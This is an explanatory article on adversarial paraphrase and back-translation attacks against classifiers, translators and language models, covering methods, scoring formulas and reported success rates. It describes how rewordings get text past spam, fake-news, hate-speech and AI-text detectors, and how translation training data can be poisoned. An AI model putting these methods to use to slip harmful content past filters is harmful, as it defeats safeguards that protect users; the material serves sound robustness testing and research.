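# Adversarial Paraphrasing and Back-Translation Attacks on Machine Translation and Other Language Systems

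## What adversarial paraphrases are

An adversarial paraphrase is a rewording of a text that keeps its meaning for a human reader but makes a language system give a wrong output. The change can be as small as a contraction. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives an example from BiDAF, a system that answers questions by copying a phrase from an accompanying paragraph. One paragraph said that several high-profile cases in the United States had led to closer scrutiny of teacher misconduct. When asked "What has been the result of this publicity?", BiDAF correctly answered "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". When "What has" was changed to "What's", it answered "teacher misconduct", which wrongly makes the misconduct a result of the publicity.

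When Ribeiro and colleagues applied the same kind of contraction (a "what" plus a verb such as "is" or "has") across their test data, 2% of the answers that BiDAF had got right became wrong. Adding a second question mark made 3% wrong. In one case, it changed the answer for the length of the Rhine from 1,230 km to "more than 1,050,000".

Developers look for such rewordings because real users type them, and a system that fails on "what's" will fail in ordinary use. Other people reword text to get it past a filter. Spammers did this first, and were already wording emails to fool early classifiers in 2004, according to Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*. The paper also shows a story that a fake-news detector had labelled fake with 100% confidence. After light rewording ("Man" in the headline became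 "Guy", "drive-thru" became "drive-through"), the detector labelled it real with 77% confidence. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, worry that hate speech could get past filters in the same way.

It is much less clear how often spammers or propagandists use algorithms to search for paraphrases. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring rather than by optimisation. The study examined pictures of web pages, so it isn't evidence about wording, but it is a reason not to assume that laboratory attacks reflect current practice.

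### The two conditions

Write f for the target system (the system under test), x for the original text and x′ for the rewording. Ribeiro and colleagues require two things of an adversarial paraphrase:

SemEq(x, x′) = 1 and f(x) ≠ f(x′)

SemEq equals 1 if the two texts have the same meaning and 0 if they do not. People are the final judges, but in practice a program usually decides by comparing a similarity score to a cut-off.

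The formula requires only that the output change, but if the system got x wrong to begin with, the change may be a correction. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore ran their user studies only on inputs that the system had first handled correctly. If a question has only one right answer, any change from a correct output is an error. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes the same restriction in its definition.

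Translation needs more care because a sentence has many good translations. Rewording the source usually changes the output, often harmlessly. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) therefore ask that an attack preserve meaning on the source side and destroy it on the target side. As an example of a bad attack, they replace "he's very adversarial" with "he's very friendly". The translation changes completely, but this is correct because the source now has a different meaning.

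In some tasks, a paraphrase can also change the correct answer while keeping the meaning. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label.

A paraphrase is called adversarial because of how someone chose it, and its text can look ordinary. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models ordinary paraphrases that nobody had selected for causing errors. Average accuracy typically changed by 5 percentage points or less, but up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong answers when the wording changed. An attacker who can try many wordings of a question can exploit this instability, because the attacker needs only one that causes an error.

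### Why "small" has to mean small in meaning

Research on adversarial examples first became widespread with images. Pixel values are numbers on a nearly continuous scale, so an attacker can change thousands of them too slightly for the eye to notice and still change an image classifier's output. Michel and colleagues point out that in text, a reader can generally see even one altered character, and that there is no standard measure of distance between sentences comparable to numerical distance for images.

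Counting edits is not a reliable way to tell whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Morris and colleagues change the meaning of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" by replacing just one word, "summer's", with "winter's". Larger edits can preserve meaning. A volunteer in the experiments of Ribeiro and colleagues turned "Also great directing and photography" into "Photography and directing were on point", which other people accepted as equivalent and which fooled the sentiment classifier. On film reviews, the volunteers' rewordings differed from the originals by 43 characters on average, compared with 9 for the automatic method.

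Attackers must therefore be limited to changes that preserve meaning, which testers have to check case by case. Researchers study separately whether a reader would suspect tampering. For example, changing "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning but would look odd in a sonnet.

### Classifiers, translators and embeddings

A text classifier assigns a sentence, paragraph or document one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, or positive or negative. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter, 2021) covers only classification, leaving out tasks in which a system has to write text.

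In a neural translation system, an encoder converts the source sentence into numbers, and a decoder generates the translated text from them. Training adjusts the system's internal values, θ, to maximise P(target sentence | source sentence; θ), the probability of the human translations in the training data given their sources.

Both kinds of system need words in numerical form. A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and training usually places words that occur in similar contexts close together. An attacker can look for substitutes among a word's embedding neighbours, the words with the nearest vectors. But opposites also occur in similar contexts, so a neighbour is not guaranteed to be a synonym. For example, "good" and "bad" both fit into "This movie is so ...", and their vectors can lie close together.

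### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the system's internals. NIST's definition includes the training data, the architecture and the settings used in training. The gradient matters most in practice. It is calculated from the system's internal values and indicates how the system's error would change if a given word's vector moved. Michel and colleagues use it to choose which word to replace and what to replace it with. Few outsiders have this access to a commercial product, but developers have it to their own systems and can use white-box tests to see how bad the worst case might be.

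A black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the system's outputs. Some systems return a confidence score, which the attacker can use to check whether a rewording has moved the system closer to an error. Others return only the label or the translation. The tests by Ribeiro and colleagues were black-box, so the same method worked on systems for reading comprehension, film reviews and questions about images.

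In a transfer attack, the attacker finds a paraphrase that defeats a substitute system, then tries it on the real target. The substitute may be a public model or one the attacker trained for the purpose. NIST mentions researchers who got past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint after training such a shadow model.

The three kinds of access give very different results. *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase* (Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks on eight systems that translate from English into German, Czech or Chinese. An attack counted as successful if it damaged the translation more than it altered the source. All eight black-box attacks succeeded. When the researchers tried each set of paraphrases on the seven other systems, only 2 of the 56 transfers succeeded. That rose to 16 when they had reference translations (human translations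 used to score the output) while crafting the attack. The lower figure is more realistic, because a real attacker would rarely have a human translation of every sentence.

### Raw and valid success

Attack papers usually report the raw success rate, which is the share of inputs for which the attack changed the output. It includes rewordings that passed an automated check on meaning but that a person would reject. The valid success rate counts an input only if people judge the rewording equivalent to the original and the system's output for it is wrong.

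Herel and colleagues measured both for TextFooler, a widely used attack that swaps words for others with nearby embeddings until a classifier changes its label. For each collection of texts, they attacked 1,000 items, then showed 100 of the altered texts beside their originals to five fluent English speakers. The figures below are for the attack with its usual automatic check on meaning, the Universal Sentence Encoder, which compares vectors for whole sentences.

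| Texts | Raw success | Valid success |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 96.4% | 41.5% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 90.5% | 7.2% |
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% |
| Hate-speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% |

The Yelp figure corresponds to about 8 acceptable pairs in the 100 that the raters saw, so a different sample could easily have moved it by several points. The valid rates may also be too high, because the raters judged whether two texts had "similar meaning". Morris and colleagues had already warned that people will call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and required an average of 4. TextFooler's rewordings averaged 3.28.

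They then tightened the attack's automatic checks until these agreed with human judgement, and ran it again. Success fell from over 80% to under 20%, but this doesn't show that the classifiers were robust. When Herel and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but replaced the sentence encoder with one better at telling opposites apart, valid success on Yelp rose from 7.2% to 36.7%. Many usable paraphrases already existed, but the weaker check had let the attack stop at a bad one before finding them.

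The valid rate also depends on how many candidates the attacker may try. Ribeiro and colleagues attacked a system that answers questions about images. They produced a valid error in 36% of comparisons with a single automatically chosen paraphrase per input, and in 45% when people could pick the best of five.

Current language models are harder to fool with paraphrases but still vulnerable. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a paraphrase generator to provoke factual errors and counted only questions that a model had first answered correctly. One paraphrase per question made OpenAI's GPT-5 fail on 6.2% of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and 9.9% of SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual queries. With five paraphrases to choose from, the failure rates rose to 14.6% and 26.0%. Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, failed on about 87% of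 both sets.

These figures fall between raw and valid, because another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether each paraphrase was equivalent. Such judges can be accurate on ordinary paraphrases. When Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 pairs that their automatic filters had passed, agreement ranged from 92% to 98% depending on the dataset. But an attack selects for wrong answers, and a question whose meaning has drifted is more likely to get an answer that counts as wrong, so the judge's mistakes will tend to be concentrated among the successful attacks.

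### Two meanings of "back-translation"

In paraphrase research, back-translation means translating a text into another language, called the pivot language, and back. The result usually has the same meaning in somewhat different words. Ribeiro and colleagues used Portuguese and French as pivot languages to produce their candidate paraphrases. Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Principled Paraphrase Generation with Parallel Corpora*, call the procedure round-trip translation, the clearer name. Wieting, Mallinson and Gimpel (2017), in *Learning Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings from Back-Translated Bitext*, found these paraphrases about as useful as hand-written ones for training sentence embeddings.

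Builders of translation systems also use "back-translation" for a way of making training data. Suppose a developer wants a German-to-English translator but has too few German sentences with English translations. The developer runs English text through an English-to-German system and adds the resulting pairs to the training set. This method translates the text only once and is not meant to produce a paraphrase. The two senses are easy to confuse. VentureBeat's *Attackers can elicit toxic behavior from AI translation systems, study finds* described the training method as translating text into another language and back.

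The study behind that article, *Putting words into the system's mouth* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), describes a different attack. An attacker plants English sentences that attach an insult to a name, such as "reprobate Albert Einstein", where a developer is likely to collect them. The English-to-German system sometimes drops the insult, so the training set pairs a clean German sentence with an insulting English one, and the finished translator learns to add the insult. The attack worked when poisoned sentences made up 0.02% of the training set. NIST classes this as poisoning, which happens during training, whereas an adversarial paraphrase is an evasion attack on a finished system. Poisoning also falls outside the definition above because a poisoned translator already gets the original sentence wrong, so there is no correct output for a paraphrase to spoil.

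## Generating sentence paraphrases by translating out and back

Anyone with a translation system can make paraphrases by back-translation, without training a new model or writing them by hand. The same model can translate in both directions. In *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written Hindi, the model can be either a dedicated translator or a general language model.

One round trip gives one paraphrase, which may turn out to be a copy of the original. An attacker wants a large paraphrase set, because most rewordings will not cause an error. The full procedure therefore has five steps:

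1. Translate the sentence into one or more pivot languages, keeping several translations in each.
2. Translate each of these back, again keeping several outputs.
3. Remove copies of the original and merge duplicates.
4. Score each remaining candidate for how well it keeps the meaning.
5. Discard candidates that score below a cut-off.

With two pivot languages, five translations into each, and five translations back from each of those, the attacker starts with 50 candidates.

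### Beam search

A translation system produces several translations of one sentence by beam search. The decoder generates one word at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next word. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. Beam search keeps the k most probable partial sentences (k is the beam size), extends each with every possible next word, and again keeps the k most probable.

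Suppose k is 2, and the most probable first words are "the" (0.5) and "a" (0.4). If the most probable next word is "film" (0.3) after "the" and "movie" (0.6) after "a", then "the film" has probability 0.15 and "a movie" has 0.24. A decoder that kept only the most probable word at each step would have dropped "a" at the start and missed the more probable phrase. Beam search returns k complete sentences in order of probability.

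A larger beam gives more candidates, but the additional ones are less probable and often differ from the first by only a word or two. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, tried a variant called diverse beam search, which favours outputs that differ from one another. Crowd workers judged that 49% of its outputs were not paraphrases of the original.

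Keeping several translations in the pivot language can preserve meaning that a single translation loses. If the attacker keeps only one French translation, the French-to-English system can't recover whatever that sentence leaves out. To measure the effect, Mallinson, Sennrich and Lapata (2017), in *Paraphrasing Revisited with Neural Machine Translation*, used round-trip probabilities to score 26,455 pairs of English words and phrases and compared the scores with human ratings of similarity. The correlation was 0.30 with a single French translation and 0.46 with up to 200 (1 would be perfect agreement in ranking). Using French, German and Czech together raised it only to 0.52, which Czech alone also reached. For scoring, adding translations in one language helped more than adding languages.

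### Choosing the pivots

The choice of language strongly affects the candidate paraphrases. Federmann, Elachqar and Quirk (2019), in *Multilingual Whispers*, translated 500 English sentences into six languages and back, then asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how accurately the results conveyed the original meaning. They also counted how many words had changed, ignoring function words such as "the".

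| Pivot | Meaning kept | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| French | 71.5 | 3.7 |
| German | 70.9 | 3.8 |
| Russian | 68.7 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 61.6 | 5.7 |
| Japanese | 59.7 | 5.4 |
| Arabic | 58.3 | 5.0 |
| Japanese, then Chinese | 43.5 | 6.0 |
| Chinese, then Japanese | 40.6 | 6.4 |

The single-pivot figures are averages across human translation, machine translation, and machine translation corrected by people. Machine translation scored about as well as human translators (64.6 against 63.1). Untrained people who rewrote the sentences in English scored 87.1, but they changed only about one word per sentence.

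All the scores might be higher on cleaner text, because Federmann and colleagues deliberately picked sentences with slang and mistakes from Reddit and the emails of the energy company Enron. Typical translation errors were lost or added negations and half-translated names. For example, "Material Design", a design style, became "hardware design".

Later work has found the same trade-off. In *Semantic Parsing in Limited Resource Conditions* (2023), back-translation through Chinese gave some of the most varied paraphrases, but a smaller share of them survived filtering than for any other method tested. In *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025), NLLB, an open translation model that covers many languages, turned the company name "tenaska" into "Fish" when translating into Chinese and back. Even so, *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) used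 Japanese as its pivot because unrelated languages tend to give more diverse paraphrases. A distant pivot suits an attacker who can reliably check that the meaning is preserved, but otherwise French or German is safer.

An attacker can also use many pivot languages at once. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) built a paraphraser that uses a single multilingual model to translate through 41 languages in about three seconds. They built it to suggest other ways to word the English for users writing messages to be translated into a language they did not know.

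To avoid overwhelming the user, Zouhar and colleagues grouped paraphrases that contained the same words, ignoring word order and function words. They showed one from each group, with the largest groups first. This ranking makes sense because a wording produced through many languages has probably kept the meaning. An attacker, however, should merge only exact copies. Zouhar and colleagues' method would treat "What has been cut?" and "What's been cut?" as near-duplicates, and contractions like this are among the changes that caused errors in Ribeiro and colleagues' tests.

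### Back-translating requests to a digital assistant

*Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (Einolghozati et al., 2019) applied most of this procedure to the part of a digital assistant that interprets requests about alarms and the weather. For each request, the system had to identify the intent (such as changing an alarm) and tag details such as the time and place. It got the intent and all the details right for 87.1% of ordinary test requests.

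To get more variety, they translated the requests through Czech with Nematus, a publicly available system, and through both Czech and Spanish with Facebook's internal system. They kept the top five outputs each time and removed any that matched the original, ignoring capitalization. From the rest, they sampled only paraphrases that had changed the predicted intent.

People then relabelled the paraphrases and discarded any that were meaningless or ambiguous. They could not simply reuse the old labels, because sentences such as "Cancel the alarm" and "Pause the alarm" might pass as paraphrases but should get different responses from an assistant.

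| Pivot and translator | Accuracy on the selected paraphrases |
|---|---|
| Czech, Nematus | 28.4% |
| Czech, Facebook | 34.2% |
| Spanish, Facebook | 21.4% |

These figures are low by design because Einolghozati and colleagues selected paraphrases that changed the system's output, so they can't be used to estimate how many requests back-translation can break. Some of the failures were perfectly usable requests, such as "put all alarms on a break" for "put all alarms on pause". The pivot languages also produced different kinds of rewording. Spanish often added articles or changed verb forms ("pausing my current alarm"), while Czech gave more varied verbs ("suspend my current alarm"), so a tester who uses only one pivot will miss some weaknesses.

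### Scoring candidates with translation probabilities

Having people relabel every candidate is slow. Ribeiro and colleagues instead estimated sameness of meaning from the translation systems' own probabilities, building on the method of Mallinson and colleagues. Let F₁ to F_K be the pivot translations of a sentence x. In simplified form, the probability of getting the paraphrase x′ back is

P(x′|x) = P(F₁|x) · P(x′|F₁) + ... + P(F_K|x) · P(x′|F_K)

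Each term is the probability of one route out and back. The weights P(Fᵢ|x) are rescaled to add up to 1, so a translation that the system considers doubtful counts for less. (The full method takes this weighted average at each word and multiplies the results. With several pivot languages, it also averages over the languages.)

The same value of P(x′|x) can indicate a good paraphrase of one sentence and a bad paraphrase of another, because the probabilities of all possible outputs for a given sentence must add up to 1. If a sentence has many good paraphrases, they split that total and each gets a small share, whereas a single obvious wording would get most of it. A fixed cutoff on P(x′|x) therefore can't reliably separate good paraphrases from bad ones.

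Ribeiro and colleagues corrected for this by dividing by the probability that the round trip returns the original sentence unchanged:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

P(x|x) shows how thinly the probability is spread around x. The minimum caps the score at 1 when x is oddly worded and the round trip is more likely to return a smoother version than x itself.

Here is an example with invented probabilities:

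| Original | Candidate | P(original returns) | P(candidate) | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I thought the acting was rather dull. | I found the acting quite boring. | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| Where is the blue van? | Where is the blue truck? | 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |

The candidate with the truck has the higher raw probability (0.0003 against 0.0002), although it is about a different vehicle. After the division, the reworded review scores more than 30 times higher.

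To set the cut-off, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers which candidates were equivalent to their originals. They chose S = 0.0008, the value that best separated the candidates the workers accepted from those they rejected. The review in the example passes this cut-off, but the truck does not.

A cut-off of 0.0008 allows a candidate to be up to 1,250 times less probable than the original, but a few word changes can exceed that limit because sentence probabilities are products of word probabilities. If each changed word is ten times less probable than the word it replaces, three changes give a score of 0.001, which passes, and four give 0.0001, which fails. This helps to explain why the method finds mostly small edits. On questions about images, its paraphrases differed from the originals by 6.2 characters on average, compared with 18.1 for human-written ones.

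The score is also often too high when a preposition changes, such as from "on" to "in", and it is biased towards common words. The translation models were inaccurate on long texts, so the method works only on single sentences.

### Comparing human and automatic paraphrases

Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether the program could match people at finding adversarial paraphrases. They took 100 questions about images and 100 sentences from film reviews, all of which the target systems had handled correctly. Three crowd workers paraphrased each item to try to change the system's output. Each worker had ten attempts, saw immediately whether an attempt had worked, and submitted the successful paraphrase closest in meaning to the original.

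The program submitted its highest-scoring successful paraphrase. In a second version, a worker picked the closest from the program's top five. At least ten other people then rated each submission from 1 to 5 for similarity of meaning, and a submission counted only if its median rating was 4 or more. Each column below is based on 300 comparisons.

| Who found a valid adversarial paraphrase | Images: program alone | Images: person picks from five | Reviews: program alone | Reviews: person picks from five |
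|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48% | 42% | 59% | 54% |
| Only the human writer | 16% | 13% | 15% | 13% |
| Only the program | 18% | 24% | 16% | 21% |
| Both | 18% | 21% | 10% | 12% |

On the reviews, the program alone succeeded in 26% of comparisons and the human writers in 25%. When a person picked from the program's top five, the success rate rose to 33%, so the program had ranked some good paraphrases below worse ones.

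In about a third of comparisons, either the program or people succeeded where the other failed. The program found tiny changes that people had missed, such as "What sort of meat" for "What kind of meat". People restructured whole sentences, turning "Where is the blue van?" into "What is the blue van's location?". They also added details from the picture, such as that some suitcases were "sitting on the shelf". Back-translation rarely produces such rewordings because translation models tend to keep the original sentence structure. A thorough test would use paraphrases from both sources.

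### Turning single cases into rules

A list of hundreds of failures is hard to act on, so Ribeiro and colleagues generalised them into search-and-replace rules. For example, if changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" causes an error, the program first finds the smallest changed stretch of text, which gives the rule "What → Which". It then generates narrower versions that include the neighbouring word ("What color → Which color") and broader ones that replace words with parts of speech ("What NOUN → Which NOUN").

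Next, it discards any rule that keeps the meaning in less than 90% of cases, according to S. "What → Which" fails because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". From the remaining rules, the program picks a small set R that maximises

Σₓ max over r in R of S(x, r(x)) · A(x, r(x))

Here r(x) is the sentence after applying rule r, and A is 1 if the rule causes an error without changing the meaning, and 0 otherwise. Because only the best rule for each sentence counts, a second rule that causes errors on the same sentences adds little. Finding the best possible set would take too long, so the program repeatedly adds whichever rule improves the total most. For sums of this kind, this method is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

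The resulting rules were simple. Changing "What NOUN" to "Which NOUN" made 3.9% of the image system's correct answers wrong, because the training data had no questions beginning with "Which". Changing "color" to "colour" made another 2.2% wrong.

Twenty-six people with graduate-level training in machine learning or language processing then wrote their own rules and reviewed 20 of the program's. Their own rules turned 3.0% of correct answers about images and 3.3% of correct review labels into errors. The program's rules that they accepted did so for 14.2% and 10.9%, and reviewing rules took less time than writing them. On the image questions, they accepted fewer than 9 of the 20 rules on average, although all 20 had passed the 90% test. The automatic score was useful for narrowing down the rules, but a person still had to make the final decision.

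### Fifty million pairs from Czech subtitles

Running two translation systems for each new sentence is slow, and the paraphrases stay close to the original structure. Researchers therefore began using back-translation to make training data for dedicated paraphrasers. The best-known collection is *ParaNMT-50M* (Wieting and Gimpel, 2018).

Wieting and Gimpel started with CzEng, a collection of over 51 million sentences in both Czech and English, many of them from film subtitles. Since the Czech versions already existed, they only had to translate each one back into English. They used a beam size of 12, kept the top output, and paired it with the English sentence already in the collection. This took more than 10,000 GPU hours. One pair is "it was good in spite of the taste" and "despite the flavor, it felt good".

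They did not choose Czech for its linguistic properties. Wieting and colleagues had earlier found little difference between Czech, German and French. The type of text mattered more than the language, and the subtitles offered short sentences with varied structures.

To check quality, Wieting and Gimpel sorted the pairs by an automatic similarity score and had two native speakers judge 100 pairs from each of five score ranges. In the top range, which held 18 million pairs, 86 of the 100 were strong paraphrases. In the bottom range, which held 4 million, only 2 were. The others in that range often failed because the original collection had matched the wrong sentences. Wieting and Gimpel estimated that about 30 million pairs in total were strong paraphrases. Anyone training a paraphraser on this data should filter it by score first.

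### Controlling the sentence structure

Iyyer and colleagues used ParaNMT-50M to train a paraphraser that rewrites a sentence to fit a given grammatical structure. They used a parser to identify the structure of each sentence in the back-translated pairs. The model received the first sentence of a pair and the structure of the second, and learned to produce the second sentence. They also trained it on each pair in reverse so that it would not just learn patterns in the translation system's output.

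A user only needs to supply a template giving the top two levels of a parse, such as "a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase" for "She drove home." One model expands the template into a full parse, and a second writes the paraphrase. Given a template that starts with a prepositional phrase, the system turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".

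Some templates do not suit the sentence. A question template turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?". Iyyer and colleagues therefore filtered the outputs by word overlap and sentence-embedding similarity.

They compared the system with plain back-translation through Czech. Three crowd workers rated each of 100 pairs, all chosen so that the paraphrase had a different structure from the original.

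| System | Grammatical paraphrase | Ungrammatical paraphrase | Not a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain back-translation | 65.0% | 17.3% | 17.7% |
| Syntax-controlled, from a template | 62.3% | 19.3% | 18.3% |
| Syntax-controlled, from a full parse | 63.7% | 14.0% | 22.3% |

The methods produced paraphrases of about the same quality, but their attack results differed. Iyyer and colleagues gave each method ten tries per input against two classifiers. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified the logical relation between two sentences. They counted an input as broken if the classifier labelled the original correctly but got at least one paraphrase wrong. Crowd workers then labelled a sample of the successful paraphrases to check whether the original label still applied.

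| Task and system | Inputs broken | Original label still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, plain back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| Film reviews, syntax-controlled | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| Sentence pairs, plain back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% |
| Sentence pairs, syntax-controlled | 33.8% | 77.7% |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough valid success rate. The rate is about 32% for the syntax-controlled system and 14% for plain back-translation on film reviews, and about 26% and 17% on sentence pairs. These are probably overestimates, because a paraphrase can keep its label while losing some of its meaning. For example, one successful attack changed a description of characters built "from figure to backstory" to "from memory to backstory", which is still positive but has a different meaning.

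Back-translation mostly swapped words, and more than a quarter of its outputs had the same top-level structure as the original. The syntax-controlled system produced sentences that back-translation rarely produces. *ParaAMR* (2023) gets structural variety by using a graph of the sentence's meaning as the pivot instead of another language. Its paraphrases varied more in structure than those in earlier collections and were about as similar in meaning to the originals.

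### Paraphrasers trained to attack

These generators produce paraphrases without taking the target system into account, so the attacker then has to test whether any of the paraphrases work. More recent attacks train the paraphraser against the target, so that it learns which rewordings cause errors.

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, first trained mT5, a multilingual language model, on ordinary paraphrases in five languages. They then trained it further to lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The training objective also rewarded similar sentence embeddings, text in the same language as the original, variety, and staying close to the original paraphraser. This training is white-box because it uses the classifier's gradients.

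Once trained, the model generates 32 candidates for each text using diverse beam search. The attacker tests them all on the classifier and picks the one with the best automatic quality score among those that change the label. Word-substitution attacks often needed 512 or more queries per text to outperform this attack.

The success rate here depends on automatic checks of meaning, fluency and language, and some of the published examples would fail a human check. In one, a French review called a new battery disappointing and hardly better than the old one. The attack changed the review to say that the battery was much better, and the classifier then correctly labelled it positive. *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, has a similar problem. One of its successful attacks on a financial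 text changed a previous sales figure from EUR 59.9 million to "EUR 59".

Such errors are not surprising, because training rewards whatever changes the label, and changing the meaning is an easy way to do that. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) uses a stricter check called mutual implication, which tests whether each text follows from the other. "Much better" does not follow from "hardly better", so a good implication model should catch the battery example. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) also builds its constraints into the training reward. Attack training raised its paraphraser's success rate on two datasets.

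### Prompted language models

An attacker can now also ask a language model for paraphrases. *Mind the Language Gap* (2025) asked models for 2, 5 or 10 paraphrases of a text in one prompt, so that each would differ from the others. Asking for more did not make the paraphrases less similar to the original. The average cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, stayed between 0.85 and 0.95. This suggests that the paraphrases kept the original meaning but does not prove it, since texts with opposite meanings can also have similar embeddings.

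Language models can also use feedback to revise their paraphrases. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), three models reworded true and deceptive statements to reverse a lie-detecting classifier's predictions. After each attempt, the next prompt included the previous attempts and the classifier's response. Human attackers were given the same task. This black-box attack needs no training or separate search program, because the model uses the failed attempts to propose each new wording.

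*DetectRL-X* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, provides the most direct recent comparison of back-translation with other paraphrasing methods. On back-translated text, the two detectors that are trained classifiers always scored at least 84 out of 100, and usually above 95. They never scored above 67 on text reworded by a sequence-to-sequence paraphraser, which reads the whole text and writes a new version. A decoder-based paraphraser, the design behind most chat models, lowered one detector's scores to between 45 and 84.

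Back-translation was by far the weakest of these attacks, perhaps because it keeps so much of the original structure. But the scores don't measure how well each method kept the meaning, and a detector of AI-written text may rely on different features than a sentiment classifier or translator does.

For a new test, a language model is probably the better first choice, with back-translation as a cheap and repeatable baseline. Back-translation with an open model also gives the attacker the probabilities needed to calculate S. Many commercial language models do not provide these probabilities, so an attacker who uses one needs a separate check on meaning.

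## Generating word and phrase substitutions from embeddings and paraphrase tables

Back-translation can change many parts of a sentence at once, which makes it hard to tell which change caused an error. An attacker can instead replace only single words or short phrases. The replacements can come from word embeddings or a table of known paraphrases.

### Building a list of neighbours

To find a word's embedding neighbours, a program compares its vector with the vector of every other word in the vocabulary. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

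cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The dot product u · v is the sum of each number in u multiplied by the number in the same position in v. |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Here is an example with invented vectors of only two numbers. The vector for "dull" is (4, 3), which has length 5.

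| Word | Vector | Dot product with "dull" | Length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boring | (3, 4) | 24 | 5 | 0.96 |
| lively | (24, 7) | 117 | 25 | 0.94 |
| slow | (5, 12) | 56 | 13 | 0.86 |
| grey | (0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0.60 |

The attacker keeps the k most similar words, dropping any whose similarity score is below a cut-off. With k = 50 and a cut-off of 0.7, the list for "dull" is "boring", "lively" and "slow". The cut-off matters most for words with no real synonyms, such as names, which would otherwise get 50 replacements.

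### Why opposites end up as neighbours

Real neighbour lists also contain opposites like "lively", because embeddings reflect the contexts words occur in. This is easy to see with the simple vectors that *PPDB* (Ganitkevitch, Van Durme and Callison-Burch, 2013) describes, which count nearby words. In the paper's example, "the long-term" comes after "revise" 43 times and before "plans" 97 times. "The short-term" probably has similar counts, so its vector would point in nearly the same direction.

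A similarity cut-off high enough to remove most antonyms will also remove many synonyms. *Effect of Text Color on Word Embeddings* (2020) found that synonym pairs and antonym pairs had a similar range of similarity scores in word2vec, a widely used set of embeddings.

Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, corrected existing embeddings with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. These are the nearest neighbours of three words in GloVe, another common set of embeddings, before and after the correction:

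| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

The opposites are gone, but "London" and "BBC" are still not synonyms of "British".

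The method, called counter-fitting, adjusts the vectors to make the sum of three penalties as small as possible:

- For each antonym pair, the penalty is max(0, cos(u, v)), which reaches zero once the vectors are at right angles.
- For each synonym pair, the penalty is 1 − cos(u, v), which reaches zero once the vectors point in the same direction.
- For each pair of words that were close neighbours originally, the penalty is any increase in the distance between them.

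In the invented example, "dull" and "lively" would add 0.94 to the first penalty until the program moved them apart. The third penalty preserves the information already in the embeddings about words on neither list. Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, and the adjustment took less than two minutes on a laptop.

They tested the result on SimLex-999, word pairs that people rated for similarity of meaning. The correlation between GloVe's scores and the human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58. Using only antonyms from the WordNet dictionary raised it to 0.52, and using only synonyms to 0.46.

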